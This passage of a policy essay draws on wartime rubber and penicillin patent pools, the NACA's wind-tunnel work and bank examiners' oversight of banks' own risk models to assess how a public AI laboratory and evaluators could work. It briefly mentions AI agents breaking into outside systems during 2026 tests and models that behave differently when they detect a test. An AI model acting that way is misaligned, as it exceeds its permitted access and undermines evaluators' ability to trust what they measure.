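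The same dispute gives a government reason to be careful about how it asks for a company's technology. In a brief to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 38 people who work at major AI companies said they feared that punishing Anthropic would discourage open professional debate about AI's dangers. They are a tiny, self-selected group, but they include the kind of people a public project would have to recruit.

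The wartime scientists also feared that Germany might build the bomb first, while most AI experts have no such fear of a single enemy. When the war ended, many physicists returned to their universities. An emergency AI project could perhaps rely on patriotism to staff it for a few years, but a permanent laboratory would have to offer researchers a reason to stay after the emergency was over.

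## Synthetic rubber and penicillin: pooling company know-how in wartime

During the Second World War, the American government got rival companies to share their know-how for making synthetic rubber and penicillin without taking the companies over. In both programmes, firms joined a pool, whose members let one another use their patents or technical information on agreed terms. Patents contain only what inventors have written down, so officials also tried to get the firms to exchange the practical knowledge needed to run a plant.

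### A German rubber in American hands

By April 1942 Japan had overrun the plantations of Southeast Asia and cut off 97 per cent of America's natural rubber, according to *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025). The best substitute for natural rubber in tyres was Buna S, which the German chemical company IG Farben had developed in 1929. Manufacturers make it by linking two chemicals, butadiene and styrene, into long chains.

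The American rights belonged to the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, which neither made nor used rubber. In *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for a Senate subcommittee, Solo (1959) traces this to agreements of the late 1920s. Standard gave IG Farben shares worth $65 million in return for German methods of turning crude oil into petrol. The two companies also set up a joint firm to develop chemicals from oil, through which Standard acquired a minority share in the rubber processes. After war broke out in September 1939, they divided the patents. Standard took the United States and the British and French empires, and IG Farben took the rest of the world.

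Standard had already told the military about synthetic rubber in January 1939, and later proposed a joint company with the tyre makers. That plan and a second one had failed by April 1940 because of fears of an antitrust challenge. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, then cancelled a larger programme in February 1941 because he considered it a waste of money. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had started building a butadiene plant.

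Twelve days after the attack, Standard and the four largest tyre companies agreed to exchange patents and technical information through the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. Time gave much of the credit to "nudges" from the Justice Department. In March 1942 the department charged Standard with restraining trade through its dealings with IG Farben. Standard did not contest the charges and agreed to license the patents without royalties for the rest of the war. Antitrust law, which had delayed the sharing of rubber technology in 1940, thus helped to force it in 1942.

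### How the rubber pool worked

The government financed 15 plants for Buna S and leased them to rubber companies for a dollar a year, as Streb recounts in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* It also paid the companies' costs and bought the rubber. The arrangement resembled the one at the atomic plants, except that the operators or their partners brought most of the technology.

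The terms of sharing differed by product. Companies gave their Buna S patents to Rubber Reserve without payment and could use everyone else's. For butadiene and styrene, the government paid a flat royalty of an eighth of a cent per pound and left the companies to divide it.

A few large tyre makers exchanged information well enough through a technical committee. But in the butadiene and styrene programmes, much of the information had to pass through one technical adviser, who was Rubber Reserve's only technical consultant and also the part-time director of a research institute in Pittsburgh. A company could request data only if it already knew that a rival had it, and it had to justify each request. Newcomers benefited least from this system because they had the most trouble knowing what to ask for.

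The royalty created another obstacle. Suppose a company made 100 million pounds of butadiene a year and received $125,000 in royalties. It could keep the money if it used its own process, but might have to give up some of it if it adopted a rival's better one. The savings from the better process would go to the government, which paid the production costs. Solo concludes that operators had a financial reason to avoid one another's improvements. It is unclear how often this affected engineers' decisions, because the four main patent holders settled the butadiene royalties among themselves without using the formal claims procedure.

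### A choice the government could not judge

The most important technical decision was whether to make butadiene from oil or from grain alcohol. Oil was expected to yield cheaper rubber after the war, but nobody had run Standard's process on a large scale. Russia, Poland and Germany had used alcohol for years, and the United States had a huge grain surplus. Even so, the plan of early 1942 relied almost entirely on oil.

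Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, complained in July 1942 that officials with links to Standard's partners were influencing such decisions and that no disinterested expert had checked the decisions. Solo, who found no conspiracy, thought the companies dominated the programme because they had created it and no government agency could evaluate their advice. In May 1942, under pressure from farm-state senators, officials discovered that the country could make 540 million gallons of alcohol a year, almost twice their earlier figure. They then raised alcohol's share of the programme.

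That change probably saved the rubber programme. Alcohol supplied more than four fifths of the butadiene in 1943, and the alcohol plants eventually ran at about twice their rated capacity, while several of the oil plants were late or ran below theirs. Field doubts that the Normandy landings could have gone ahead in June 1944 without the alcohol plants. Oil proved cheaper in the long run, so Standard's advice was sound for a peacetime business, but the government needed rubber in 1943 and had no experts of its own to point out that its needs were different.

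American output of Buna S nevertheless grew very quickly, as Streb's figures show.

| Year | Buna S output, metric tons | Share of US rubber consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 231 | Less than 0.1 per cent |
| 1942 | 3,781 | 0.6 per cent |
| 1943 | 185,175 | 23.4 per cent |
| 1944 | 680,992 | 69.7 per cent |
| 1945 | 730,914 | 69.2 per cent |

Production of all synthetic rubbers in 1943 was still little more than a third of what a presidential committee had called for. Field also questions whether the country needed to depend on the companies' know-how. He estimates that the programme cost about $2.2 billion to build and run, roughly as much as the Manhattan Project. Buying and storing the same quantity of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million. Officials had foreseen the danger, but they would have had to spend the money before the emergency.

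### Whether pooling discouraged invention

Solo mainly criticizes the pool for rewarding companies for taking part rather than for inventing. A firm that discovered a better rubber had to share it and received the same fees as a firm that discovered nothing. By 1952 the government had spent almost $41 million on rubber research, most of it at companies and universities. Solo argues that nearly all the important advances of the period came from four companies that were outside the research contracts at the time.

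His best example is cold rubber, a tougher version of Buna S that manufacturers make at low temperatures. Goodrich, one of the large tyre makers, held nine patents on it before the war and put them into the pool. Goodrich did not pursue the idea during the war, when refrigeration equipment was scarce, or afterwards. Its researchers told Solo that their government contract left them no way to profit from it. Phillips Petroleum, which had no such contract, used German reports on the subject to develop a working process by 1949.

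Streb reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the American programme with IG Farben, which kept its patents to itself and sold at prices the German state fixed. The cost of making Buna S at IG Farben's main plant fell by 36 per cent between 1939 and 1944. American costs fell further, but almost entirely because butadiene from oil replaced butadiene from alcohol. American investigators who visited Germany at the end of the war found more advanced research than their own companies had done. The American companies soon turned that research into products, so Streb thinks they had lacked the incentive to invent rather than the ability.

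One reply to this criticism is that the programme's purpose was to make a usable rubber quickly, and a company that stopped to perfect a better one might have delayed it. The Library of Congress page *Technical Reports and Standards* notes that Rubber Reserve's reports praised the cooperation between industry and government, though the agency was judging its own work. Streb cites other historians who credit wartime patriotism for the plants' competition to produce more, but he suspects that managers and workers also wanted their plant to stay open after the war.

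The evidence on incentives is also weaker than it looks. The four inventive companies may have stayed out of the contracts because they already had promising ideas. Phillips started from German research that government teams had brought home and circulated. Streb acknowledges that nobody knows how far forced labour lowered German costs. Some of the publicly funded work was valuable outside the rubber industry. Peter Debye, a chemist at Cornell, developed a method that chemists still use to measure large molecules by the light they scatter.

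The criticism is strongest for the decade after 1945, when the emergency had passed but the government still owned the plants. Most of the companies expected to buy them eventually and had little reason to reveal a discovery before then.

### Selling the plants

Congress ordered the sale in 1953, and the government sold most of the plants in 1955. Each Buna S plant attracted a single bid, from the company that already ran it, except one in Los Angeles that went to a subsidiary of Shell. Eight butadiene plants attracted 15 bids, but all except one went to buyers connected with the previous operators.

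The operators knew the plants best and had built their own patented processes into them. Standard claimed rights under 163 patents on butyl, a rubber used for inner tubes, and 56 on butadiene. Officials sent bidders a thick brochure of the patent agreements and told them to work out for themselves what they would be allowed to do. The state owned the buildings and machinery, but an outside buyer might have had to pay the former operator to use them.

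Canada avoided part of this problem by turning its wartime plant into a state-owned company, Polymer Corporation. Polymer hired its own staff and by 1951 had taken over all operations from private contractors. It paid dividends to the treasury and was one of the four companies that Solo credited with the main inventions. The American government could have run some of its plants the same way and kept the know-how, but it would have had to compete with private firms.

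### A public laboratory in Peoria

No American company owned penicillin when the programme began. Alexander Fleming had discovered it in London in 1928, and a group at Oxford had purified enough to try it on a few patients. In the summer of 1941, two of the group, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, came to the United States to find someone who could make it in quantity. They ended up at the Agriculture Department's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which looked for industrial uses for farm products and had experts on moulds.

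At the laboratory, Andrew Moyer suggested growing the mould in corn steep liquor, a cheap waste product of starch making, and this greatly raised the yield. The staff also looked for better moulds. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that only one of the thousand related strains in the department's collection made penicillin, but a strain from a cantaloupe in a market produced six times as much as Fleming's. University scientists later raised the yield again by exposing the mould to radiation.

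Companies knew how to grow moulds on an industrial scale. Pfizer had used a mould since 1919 to make citric acid for food and drinks, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* recounts. Bud (2011), in *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics*, argues that histories of penicillin have neglected this know-how, which a network of specialists in America and Europe had built up before the war. Keeping a huge tank of mould free of other microbes, supplied with air and at the right temperature took experience that the Oxford group did not have.

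### What the penicillin firms shared

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that also collected the atomic patents, brought the leading drug companies together in late 1941. The companies agreed to work independently and report their progress to the agency, which would pass on a company's results only with its permission. In early 1942, Merck and Squibb made a closer agreement to share information, and Pfizer joined them that September.

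In 1943 the War Production Board, which allocated materials to industry, took charge of expanding penicillin output. It chose 21 of the more than 175 companies it considered and gave them priority for scarce equipment. The armed forces took most of the early supply. Companies paid for most of the new plants, with generous tax relief, and the government financed several others.

A 1942 law protected competitors from antitrust prosecution if the board's chairman certified that their cooperation was necessary for the war, and the penicillin producers received this protection. The government also effectively forced companies to license their penicillin patents to it, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*.

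*Alexander Fleming*, a medical history, calls the exchange of technical information unprecedented, but companies withheld some details of their strains and production methods because they all expected to compete after the war. Public scientists could be possessive too. In 1945, Moyer applied for foreign patents on his methods for growing the mold, which annoyed the British.

Companies also hesitated to build fermentation plants because chemists might find a cheaper way to make the drug from scratch. The government supported a large effort to find one, which Swann considers a neglected part of the story. The effort produced no practical method, and no chemist completed a full synthesis until 1957. By supporting both fermentation and synthesis, the government did not have to guess which would work.

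American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. A serious infection took roughly a million units to treat, so there was enough for about 21,000 patients in the first year and almost seven million in the third. The price then fell so far that companies turned to new antibiotics that they could patent. Pooling may therefore have reduced the reward for improving penicillin, as Solo believed it did for rubber, but the industry kept inventing.

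The government was also in a better position than it had been with rubber. Peoria's scientists could grow a strain and measure its output themselves, so officials did not have to rely on a company's claims. The government also had something to give the companies in return for information.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Five conditions helped the rubber and penicillin pools work: a guaranteed buyer, one agreed product, public money for plants, legal protection and a war. Applying these conditions to AI is an inference, because the histories of rubber and penicillin do not cover it.

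The American government bought the entire output of the Buna S plants, but it cannot offer frontier AI developers a comparable market. These companies have many other customers, and Anthropic gave up its Pentagon agreement rather than accept terms it disliked. A government order is unlikely to be large enough to make a developer reveal how it trains its best model.

Frontier AI also lacks a single agreed product. Every rubber plant worked to the same formula, and a buyer could weigh and test the result. Frontier models change every few months, and developers disagree about how to build them. But companies could agree on narrower tools, such as the filter for nuclear weapons questions that Anthropic built with government help, or software that stops an AI agent from breaking into outside systems. All developers need such tools, and a company would lose few customers by sharing them.

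Public money would buy less influence than it did in the 1940s, because AI companies and their partners already finance their own data centres. A government could still pay for shared test facilities that no single company wants to fund. The rubber programme suggests the government should also hire people who can judge the results.

Legal protection would be the easiest condition to recreate. Fear of an antitrust case could stop AI companies from agreeing to withhold a dangerous capability, much as it stopped the rubber plans of 1940. The Defense Production Act already lets the President authorise voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

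War is the hardest condition to recreate, and nobody should want one. It gave companies a common purpose and led them to accept controls they would have fought in peacetime. Rivalry with China might have some of the same effect on American AI developers, but they are also competing with one another for customers and staff. That gives them a much more immediate reason to hold back ideas than the rubber companies had, which did so because they expected to compete years later.

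The 1940s pools also had the advantage that much of what the companies shared had come from elsewhere. Buna S was a German invention more than a decade old, and penicillin came from British hospitals and universities. In an AI pool that covered training methods, each company would have to share the recent discoveries that distinguish it from its rivals. Companies would probably be more willing to share older methods, safety techniques and reports of accidents.

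The Peoria laboratory may be a better model for a public AI laboratory than the rubber plants. It used its knowledge of moulds to offer companies a better strain and a cheaper way to grow it, without trying to become a drug company itself. The nuclear weapons laboratories can already offer AI developers similar help by testing whether a model's answers would help someone build a bomb. A new laboratory would need to find other problems that companies cannot solve as well on their own.

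## The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics: a public laboratory for a private industry

The Peoria laboratory helped drug companies with one urgent wartime problem. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) did similar work for the American aircraft industry for 43 years. Private companies designed and built most of the aircraft, while the committee's engineers studied how air flows around them and published their findings.

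Congress created the committee in March 1915 by adding it to a naval spending bill. The Wright brothers' first flight had put the United States ahead in aviation, but European countries had since built aeronautical laboratories and overtaken it. *Model Research* (Roland, 1985) recounts that Congress approved only a small advisory body with $5,000 a year. The law left open the possibility that others would one day place a laboratory under the committee's direction. Members wanted one from the start, and in 1916 they obtained $85,000, most of it for a laboratory at Langley Field in Virginia.

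The committee's annual budget passed $1 million in 1930 and was above $50 million by 1950. It hired its first employee, a clerk, in 1915 and had about 8,000 staff by 1958, when it became the core of NASA.

Unpaid members governed the committee. Under the founding law, seven came from government and five from private life. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting navy secretary, had asked for a government majority because he expected private members to have commercial motives. Company engineers could join some technical subcommittees, but manufacturers had no seats on the main committee for most of its first three decades.

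By 1946 an airline executive, an aircraft maker and an engine maker held half of the committee's six private seats. Vannevar Bush, a former chairman, warned that Congress and the public would suspect them of representing their industry. His successor, Jerome Hunsaker, replied that a committee with no such members would not understand the problems it had to solve.

### The aircraft patent pool

The committee had to settle a patent dispute before its laboratory opened. In December 1916 the Wright-Martin company, which owned the Wright brothers' patent on keeping an aircraft level, demanded 5 per cent of the price of every aircraft that other American firms sold, with a minimum of $10,000 a year from each firm. Glenn Curtiss, the Wrights' main rival, also charged for his patents, and the threat of lawsuits had already driven many manufacturers out of the business. The army and navy expected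 to need thousands of aircraft and asked the committee for help.

On the committee's advice, Congress set aside $1 million to buy the patents or take them by compulsion. This put the committee in a strong position to negotiate a patent pool. Under the first draft of the pool agreement, each manufacturer would pay $200 per aircraft, of which $135 would go to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association that ran the pool. The committee expected the services to need 4,000 aircraft a year by 1919, which would have brought Wright-Martin $540,000 annually.

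The United States then entered the war, and its allies began to talk of a tenfold increase in production. The final agreement of July 1917 therefore capped payments to Wright-Martin and Curtiss at $2 million. The government could also have one company build another's design for a royalty of 1 per cent.

Some inventors called the pool an illegal trust. The Justice Department found it lawful, but the government halved the royalty in 1918. Roland thinks the pool did favour large, established companies over small inventors. The pool let manufacturers use one another's inventions, but they came to rely on the committee's wind tunnels to learn how to design better aircraft.

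### Equipment that no company had

In a wind tunnel, a fan drives air past a stationary aircraft or model so that engineers can measure the forces on it. Tests on small models can be misleading because air flows differently around a small wing than around a large one. The committee's variable-density tunnel of 1922 reduced this error by compressing the air. Its Propeller Research Tunnel, which began testing in 1927, avoided it by using full-size engines and propellers.

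The propeller tunnel was the largest in the world, with a test section 20 feet across. It needed 2,000 horsepower, more than the local power stations could supply, so the committee ran it on two surplus navy submarine engines, according to Hansen in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*.

The equipment also attracted staff. One MIT graduate turned down fifty job offers from industry in 1929 and took lower pay at Langley because he thought it was the best place to learn aeronautical research. Others were harder to recruit. George Lewis, the committee's research director, complained in 1927 that companies and universities were "too much for us in the way of offering high salaries".

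### Ten ways to cover an engine

Many aircraft of the 1920s had radial engines, whose cylinders form a ring around the shaft. Designers left the cylinders exposed so that the wind would cool them, but this created a lot of drag. In May 1926, at the committee's first conference for manufacturers, someone asked how far a metal cover, or cowling, could extend over the cylinders without overheating the engine.

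Fred Weick, who ran the propeller tunnel, planned tests of ten arrangements, from a bare engine to a completely enclosed one. He sent the plan to the armed services and interested manufacturers, who approved it. His team then mounted an engine on the front of an aircraft cabin and tried each arrangement. They adjusted each cowling until the engine stayed about as cool as it did uncovered, and only then measured the drag. Otherwise, a cowling that ruined the engine by overheating it could have tested well on drag.

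The complete cowling, No. 10, at first left some cylinders badly overheated. The team changed the opening at the nose, added baffles to guide air over the hottest parts, and designed an exit slot that let the air out slightly faster than it had entered. The engine then cooled properly, and drag fell by about 60 per cent. On a borrowed army aircraft, the cowling raised the top speed by 16 per cent, from 118 to 137 miles per hour.

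The gain in speed was smaller because the power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube of speed. Flying 16 per cent faster on the same power implies that the whole aircraft had about 36 per cent less drag at any given speed. The cowling did not reduce the drag of the wings or the undercarriage, so the drag of the whole aircraft fell by a smaller percentage than that of the part behind the engine.

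The committee published the results in November 1928 and chose not to patent the cowling. It told the press that a cowling would cost about $25 and that the industry could save more than $5 million a year, which was more than Congress had given the committee in total since 1915. Congress had declined in 1928 to pay for an even larger tunnel costing almost $1 million, but approved it the next year.

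The publicity made the cowling sound more original than it was. A British government laboratory had already published a simpler design, a ring around the cylinders. The committee's version also had to suit the shape of the aircraft behind it, and Hansen thinks it would have performed much worse on some other models of the time. He regards it as more a method than an invention. Manufacturers could read the committee's general findings, but each had to design a cowling for its own aircraft, so publication did not make their products identical.

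Langley's engineers then used the same methods to study where to place the engines. They found that engines worked best directly in front of the wing and blended into it, a layout the B-17 bomber later used, according to the historian Day.

### Testing a company's own design

During the 1920s the committee usually refused to test designs for individual companies, because such tests took time from general research and the committee did not think it could keep the results of public research secret. In 1931, after pressure from the government's budget office, the committee set terms for paid tests. It revised those terms in 1936.

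The committee would test a design for an American company only if nobody else had the necessary equipment. The company had to supply the model and deposit twice the estimated cost. The company received the results, but the committee could use them for the government's benefit and publish them if it thought the national interest required it.

Companies accepted this loss of control because they could not get the information elsewhere. The terms suited large firms better than small ones, which had less money and more to lose if a competitor learned of their only good idea. Some Langley staff thought that Boeing and Martin abused their access by using the laboratory for ordinary product development.

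Work for the armed services took priority, and during the Second World War the committee tested and helped improve every American aircraft that fought. It could recommend changes but not order them. When Lockheed's P-38 fighter had problems, for example, the company's designer Kelly Johnson ignored the committee's first solution. The services had more influence because they were buying the aircraft.

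### The late start on jet engines

The committee's most serious failure was in jet propulsion. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and pushes the aircraft forward with the exhaust. In 1923 the committee published a study in which Edgar Buckingham of the National Bureau of Standards found that a jet would use about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 250 miles per hour. His estimate was right for that speed, but aircraft later became much faster. He also assumed that a jet would need a turbine as heavy as those in factories, although engineers could already have made a lighter one.

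The committee paid little attention to engines. It produced four times as many reports on aerodynamics as on propulsion, and as late as 1937 its chairman, Joseph Ames, told the budget office that engine research needed no extra money. Germany flew a jet aircraft in 1939 and Britain in 1941. The United States began serious work on jets only in 1941, after General Henry Arnold, who led the army's air forces, learned of the German work. Arnold kept the makers of piston engines off the committee's new jet panel because he expected them to oppose such a radical change.

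Roland judges that the committee did no better and no worse on jets than the other American institutions responsible. Neither the services nor the manufacturers had asked it to do much more engine research, and its best equipment was for aerodynamics. But it had claimed for years that it anticipated the needs of aviation. Because it took so many of its questions from its customers, it was likely to overlook the same things they did.

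### Critics and admirers

Frank Tichenor of the magazine *Aero Digest* complained in 1930 that the committee's tests contributed little to science and amounted to "a kind of indoor golf". Many of his accusations were exaggerated, and he probably got some from Max Munk, a brilliant theorist who had left the committee on bad terms. Even so, Roland finds some merit in the charge that the committee preferred safe, practical problems to bold ideas. Manufacturers used the annual conferences to ask for help with their next aircraft, because a firm that lost its next contract might not survive to benefit from basic research.

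Industry's influence grew after the war. The committee wanted a national centre for supersonic research, but in 1949 Congress instead authorised three new tunnels at the committee's existing laboratories, reserved mainly for testing companies' designs. The state owned the tunnels, but the companies' needs were supposed to determine the timetable. In practice, the companies left enough time free for the committee's own research.

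Roland admits he was "much more alive to the NACA's shortcomings" than to its virtues, partly because he wanted to show that a historian on NASA's payroll could be independent. He also gives a good reason to distrust the praise in the records. Companies and military officers who needed the committee's wind tunnels had little to gain from criticising it. The committee's secretary collected their compliments in a card file more than two feet high, and Ames used such endorsements to defend the committee's independence in a 1932 letter reprinted in NASA's *Model Research*.

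James Doolittle, the committee's last chairman, wrote the foreword to Roland's history and called the committee "an undeniable success". He credited it with contributing to every American aircraft built during the country's rise to leadership in aviation. Roger Bilstein's *Orders of Magnitude* (1989), another NASA history, is also more favourable than Roland's. The best evidence for their view is that manufacturers around the world adopted the committee's cowling, and designers were still using its measurements a quarter of a century after it closed.

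### What could replace the wind tunnel in AI

Aircraft companies came to the committee because it owned equipment they needed. A public AI laboratory would lack that advantage, since the largest AI computers are privately owned. It would have to offer developers something else they could not easily provide themselves.

Classified data, such as nuclear weapons designs, is the closest equivalent because no company can buy it. But a laboratory that worked mainly with secrets could not publish its research for a whole industry, as the committee did.

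A laboratory could also run cyber ranges like those of UK AISI, with realistic copies of hospital, bank and power company networks. The break-ins of 2026, several of which began in tests, suggest that developers need better places to test their agents. But a company spending billions on computers could build its own range. A public range would have to be more realistic or more secure, perhaps because utilities would share details with the government that they would not give to an AI company.

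Shared measurement methods would probably cost the least. Researchers could take an open-weight model and change one safeguard at a time, much as Weick changed cowlings. They would first check that the model was still useful, as Weick checked that the engine stayed cool, and then measure how much harmful behaviour the safeguard prevented. Developers could adapt the safeguards that worked best to their own models. Unlike a giant wind tunnel, however, a published method is easy to copy, so companies could use it without giving the laboratory anything in return. Shared methods could therefore improve safeguards across the industry without giving officials any more access to unreleased models.

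AI measurements would also go out of date sooner than aerodynamic data. The behaviour of air does not change, so good data on a wing can stay useful for decades, while a finding about one AI model may not apply to its successor a few months later. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem that does not arise with wings.

A public AI laboratory would depend on companies' motives as much as on its equipment. Aircraft manufacturers wanted the committee's help because it made their aircraft faster and easier to sell. AI developers might welcome help in making their models more reliable or harder to hack, but they would have much less reason to volunteer for a test that could delay a release. The committee's history offers little guidance on that problem, because other officials decided whether an aircraft was safe enough to fly.

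## Resident bank examiners and the banks' own risk models

American banks that take insured deposits must accept government examiners, who can read their records, question their staff and order changes. Public evaluators of AI have to negotiate for much weaker access. But bank examiners usually know less about a bank's business than the bankers do, and some of the examiners' worst failures happened at banks they were already inspecting.

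### What examiners may see and do

During the Civil War, Congress created national banks and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to supervise them. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises banks' parent companies and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises most other state-chartered banks.

Examiners usually visit a small bank every 12 to 18 months. At the largest banks, the agencies keep permanent teams of resident examiners. Resident examiners receive internal risk reports, meet managers regularly and can ask for any record. The OCC alone had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

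Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market prices. The ratings are confidential, and the bank may not publish them. Secrecy encourages bankers to speak frankly and keeps a poor rating from starting a run on the bank. But it prevents depositors and researchers from checking the examiners' work.

If examiners find a fault, they can issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a written demand that the bank correct it. If the bank does not, the agency can issue a public order, impose a fine, remove executives or limit the bank's growth. The Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing between 2018 and 2025 after its staff opened accounts without customers' consent. The authority that chartered a bank can also close it.

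### Why regulators accepted the banks' own estimates

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before depositors do. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from leading economies, agreed that banks needed capital worth 8 per cent of their assets, after adjusting for risk. The adjustment was so crude that a loan to a solid manufacturer required as much capital as a loan to a struggling one, which let banks earn more interest on riskier loans without adding capital.

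Banks had the records needed to tell the two borrowers apart. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, if its supervisor approved them. The bank would then have to hold more capital against loans to riskier borrowers. The Basel Committee also hoped to encourage banks to improve their risk measurement, according to a passage quoted in *Basel II for Physicists*.

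The capital requirements below, for an unsecured company loan, come from Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

| Estimated chance of default within a year | Capital needed for a €100 million loan | Lending that €10 million of capital supports |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (fixed rule) | €8.0 million | €125 million |
| 0.54 per cent | €6.1 million | €164 million |
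| 0.38 per cent | €5.2 million | €193 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of its borrowers' risk from 0.54 to 0.38 per cent can lend almost €30 million more with the same capital, even though the actual risk hasn't changed. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so slightly underestimating their risk saves the most capital.

### The same borrower at two banks

Behn and colleagues studied whether German banks took advantage of this. They used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million for 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted internal models, but they were the largest and held about half of the loans.

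Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. A company could therefore have one loan from a bank that already used an approved model and another from a bank still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but the estimate affected capital only at the bank with the approved model. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected capital.

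Banks also underestimated defaults in the approved portfolios, predicting an average rate of 1.8 per cent when 2.6 per cent of loans defaulted. In the portfolios still awaiting approval, they predicted 2.6 per cent, but only 2.2 per cent defaulted. The error was largest for the quarter of model-based loans that banks reported as safest, which defaulted about nine times as often as predicted. Behn and colleagues calculate that with accurate estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of their model-based loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

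Portfolios awaiting approval did not show the same bias, and the gap persisted through the recovery. This suggests the bias was not just a result of the data beginning in a recession, when any model based on past defaults might look too optimistic. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower risk estimates for the same company. On average, banks charged higher interest on the loans in the approved portfolios, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had to infer the rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

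These findings do not prove fraud. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched to the new rules, and the errors were larger for loans made after the reform, so a bank may simply have attracted customers whom its model rated too favourably. It still held too little capital, and the large banks used the capital they saved to expand lending by about 9 per cent relative to smaller ones.

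Supervisors had approved every model, but they assessed models one at a time and did not see the interest rates on the loans. Many banks had more than a hundred models. The researchers found the bias by comparing banks with one another, largely using records that the central bank already had.

In 2017 the Basel Committee raised the minimum default estimate and stopped banks from using models to reduce their total capital requirement below 72.5 per cent of the amount required under the standard rules. If all of a bank's loans resembled the €100 million loan above, it would need at least €5.8 million of capital for each instead of €5.2 million. The European Union began phasing in this limit in 2025. The European Central Bank carried out more than 200 on-site investigations of internal models.

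Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. They favour simpler rules, although these bring back some of the crudeness that Basel II was meant to remove.

### JPMorgan's missing reports

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Traders in London had bought them for the bank's Chief Investment Office. The most detailed account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a bipartisan staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

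JPMorgan limited the office's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit. At the end of the month, the bank introduced a new model that halved the estimate, from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not reduced their positions. The office was now within its limit and could take more risk. Its derivatives portfolio tripled in the first quarter, from a net $51 billion to $157 billion. The bank later found that the model contained calculation errors and depended on staff entering data by hand, and abandoned it in May.

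The OCC's examiners lacked the data to follow this. JPMorgan left the portfolio's results out of its regular reports, and some of the office's monthly reports stopped arriving. The examiners learned how large the positions were from press reports in April, and the bank at first answered their questions with reassurances. Managers had also pressed traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*.

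But the examiners had a legal right to the missing reports and did not notice that the reports had stopped arriving. Mother Jones reports that the bank had also sent the OCC documents showing that it had breached its risk limits hundreds of times. OCC officials told the Senate that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the new risk measure should have been a red flag. The supervisors did not know enough to intervene, mainly because they had not used their access.

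### Silicon Valley Bank's unresolved warnings

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Deposit insurance did not cover 94 per cent of its deposits, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had also bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on 8 March 2023. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, when it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more.

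Unlike the OCC at JPMorgan, the Federal Reserve had identified many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had nevertheless rated its management satisfactory until the summer of 2022, while its assets roughly tripled. They then began preparing an enforcement agreement, but the bank failed before they issued it.

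Silicon Valley Bank had also changed a model instead of reducing its risk. In April 2022, when it was over its own limit for interest-rate risk, it assumed that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which lowered its measured risk.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's collapse on mismanagement by the bank and acknowledged that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led that review. His successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned another from the consulting firm Starling and announced its preliminary findings in September 2026. Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the collapse. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that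 some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and that it was unclear who had authority to decide.

The two reviews disagree about what caused the delay. Barr's team partly blamed looser rules from 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision, KQED reported. Starling found that neither the looser rules nor instructions from Randal Quarles, who then led supervision, caused the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the new review an attempt to "rewrite history" and had earlier objected to Starling's connections to Quarles. Several former Federal Reserve employees refused to take part, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, and the full report was still unpublished in September. But both reviews found that supervisors had enough information to act sooner, which matters more for judging what access achieves.

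Lenient ratings can also help a bank's executives defend themselves later. *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that SVB's former finance chief testified at a June 2026 trial over the FDIC's claims of mismanagement that the bank had consistently received satisfactory ratings.

### Whether examiners come to share the bank's view

Resident examiners see the same bankers every day, depend on them for explanations and may later want to work for them. Even without bribery, they may begin to see problems as the bank does, which economists call regulatory capture.

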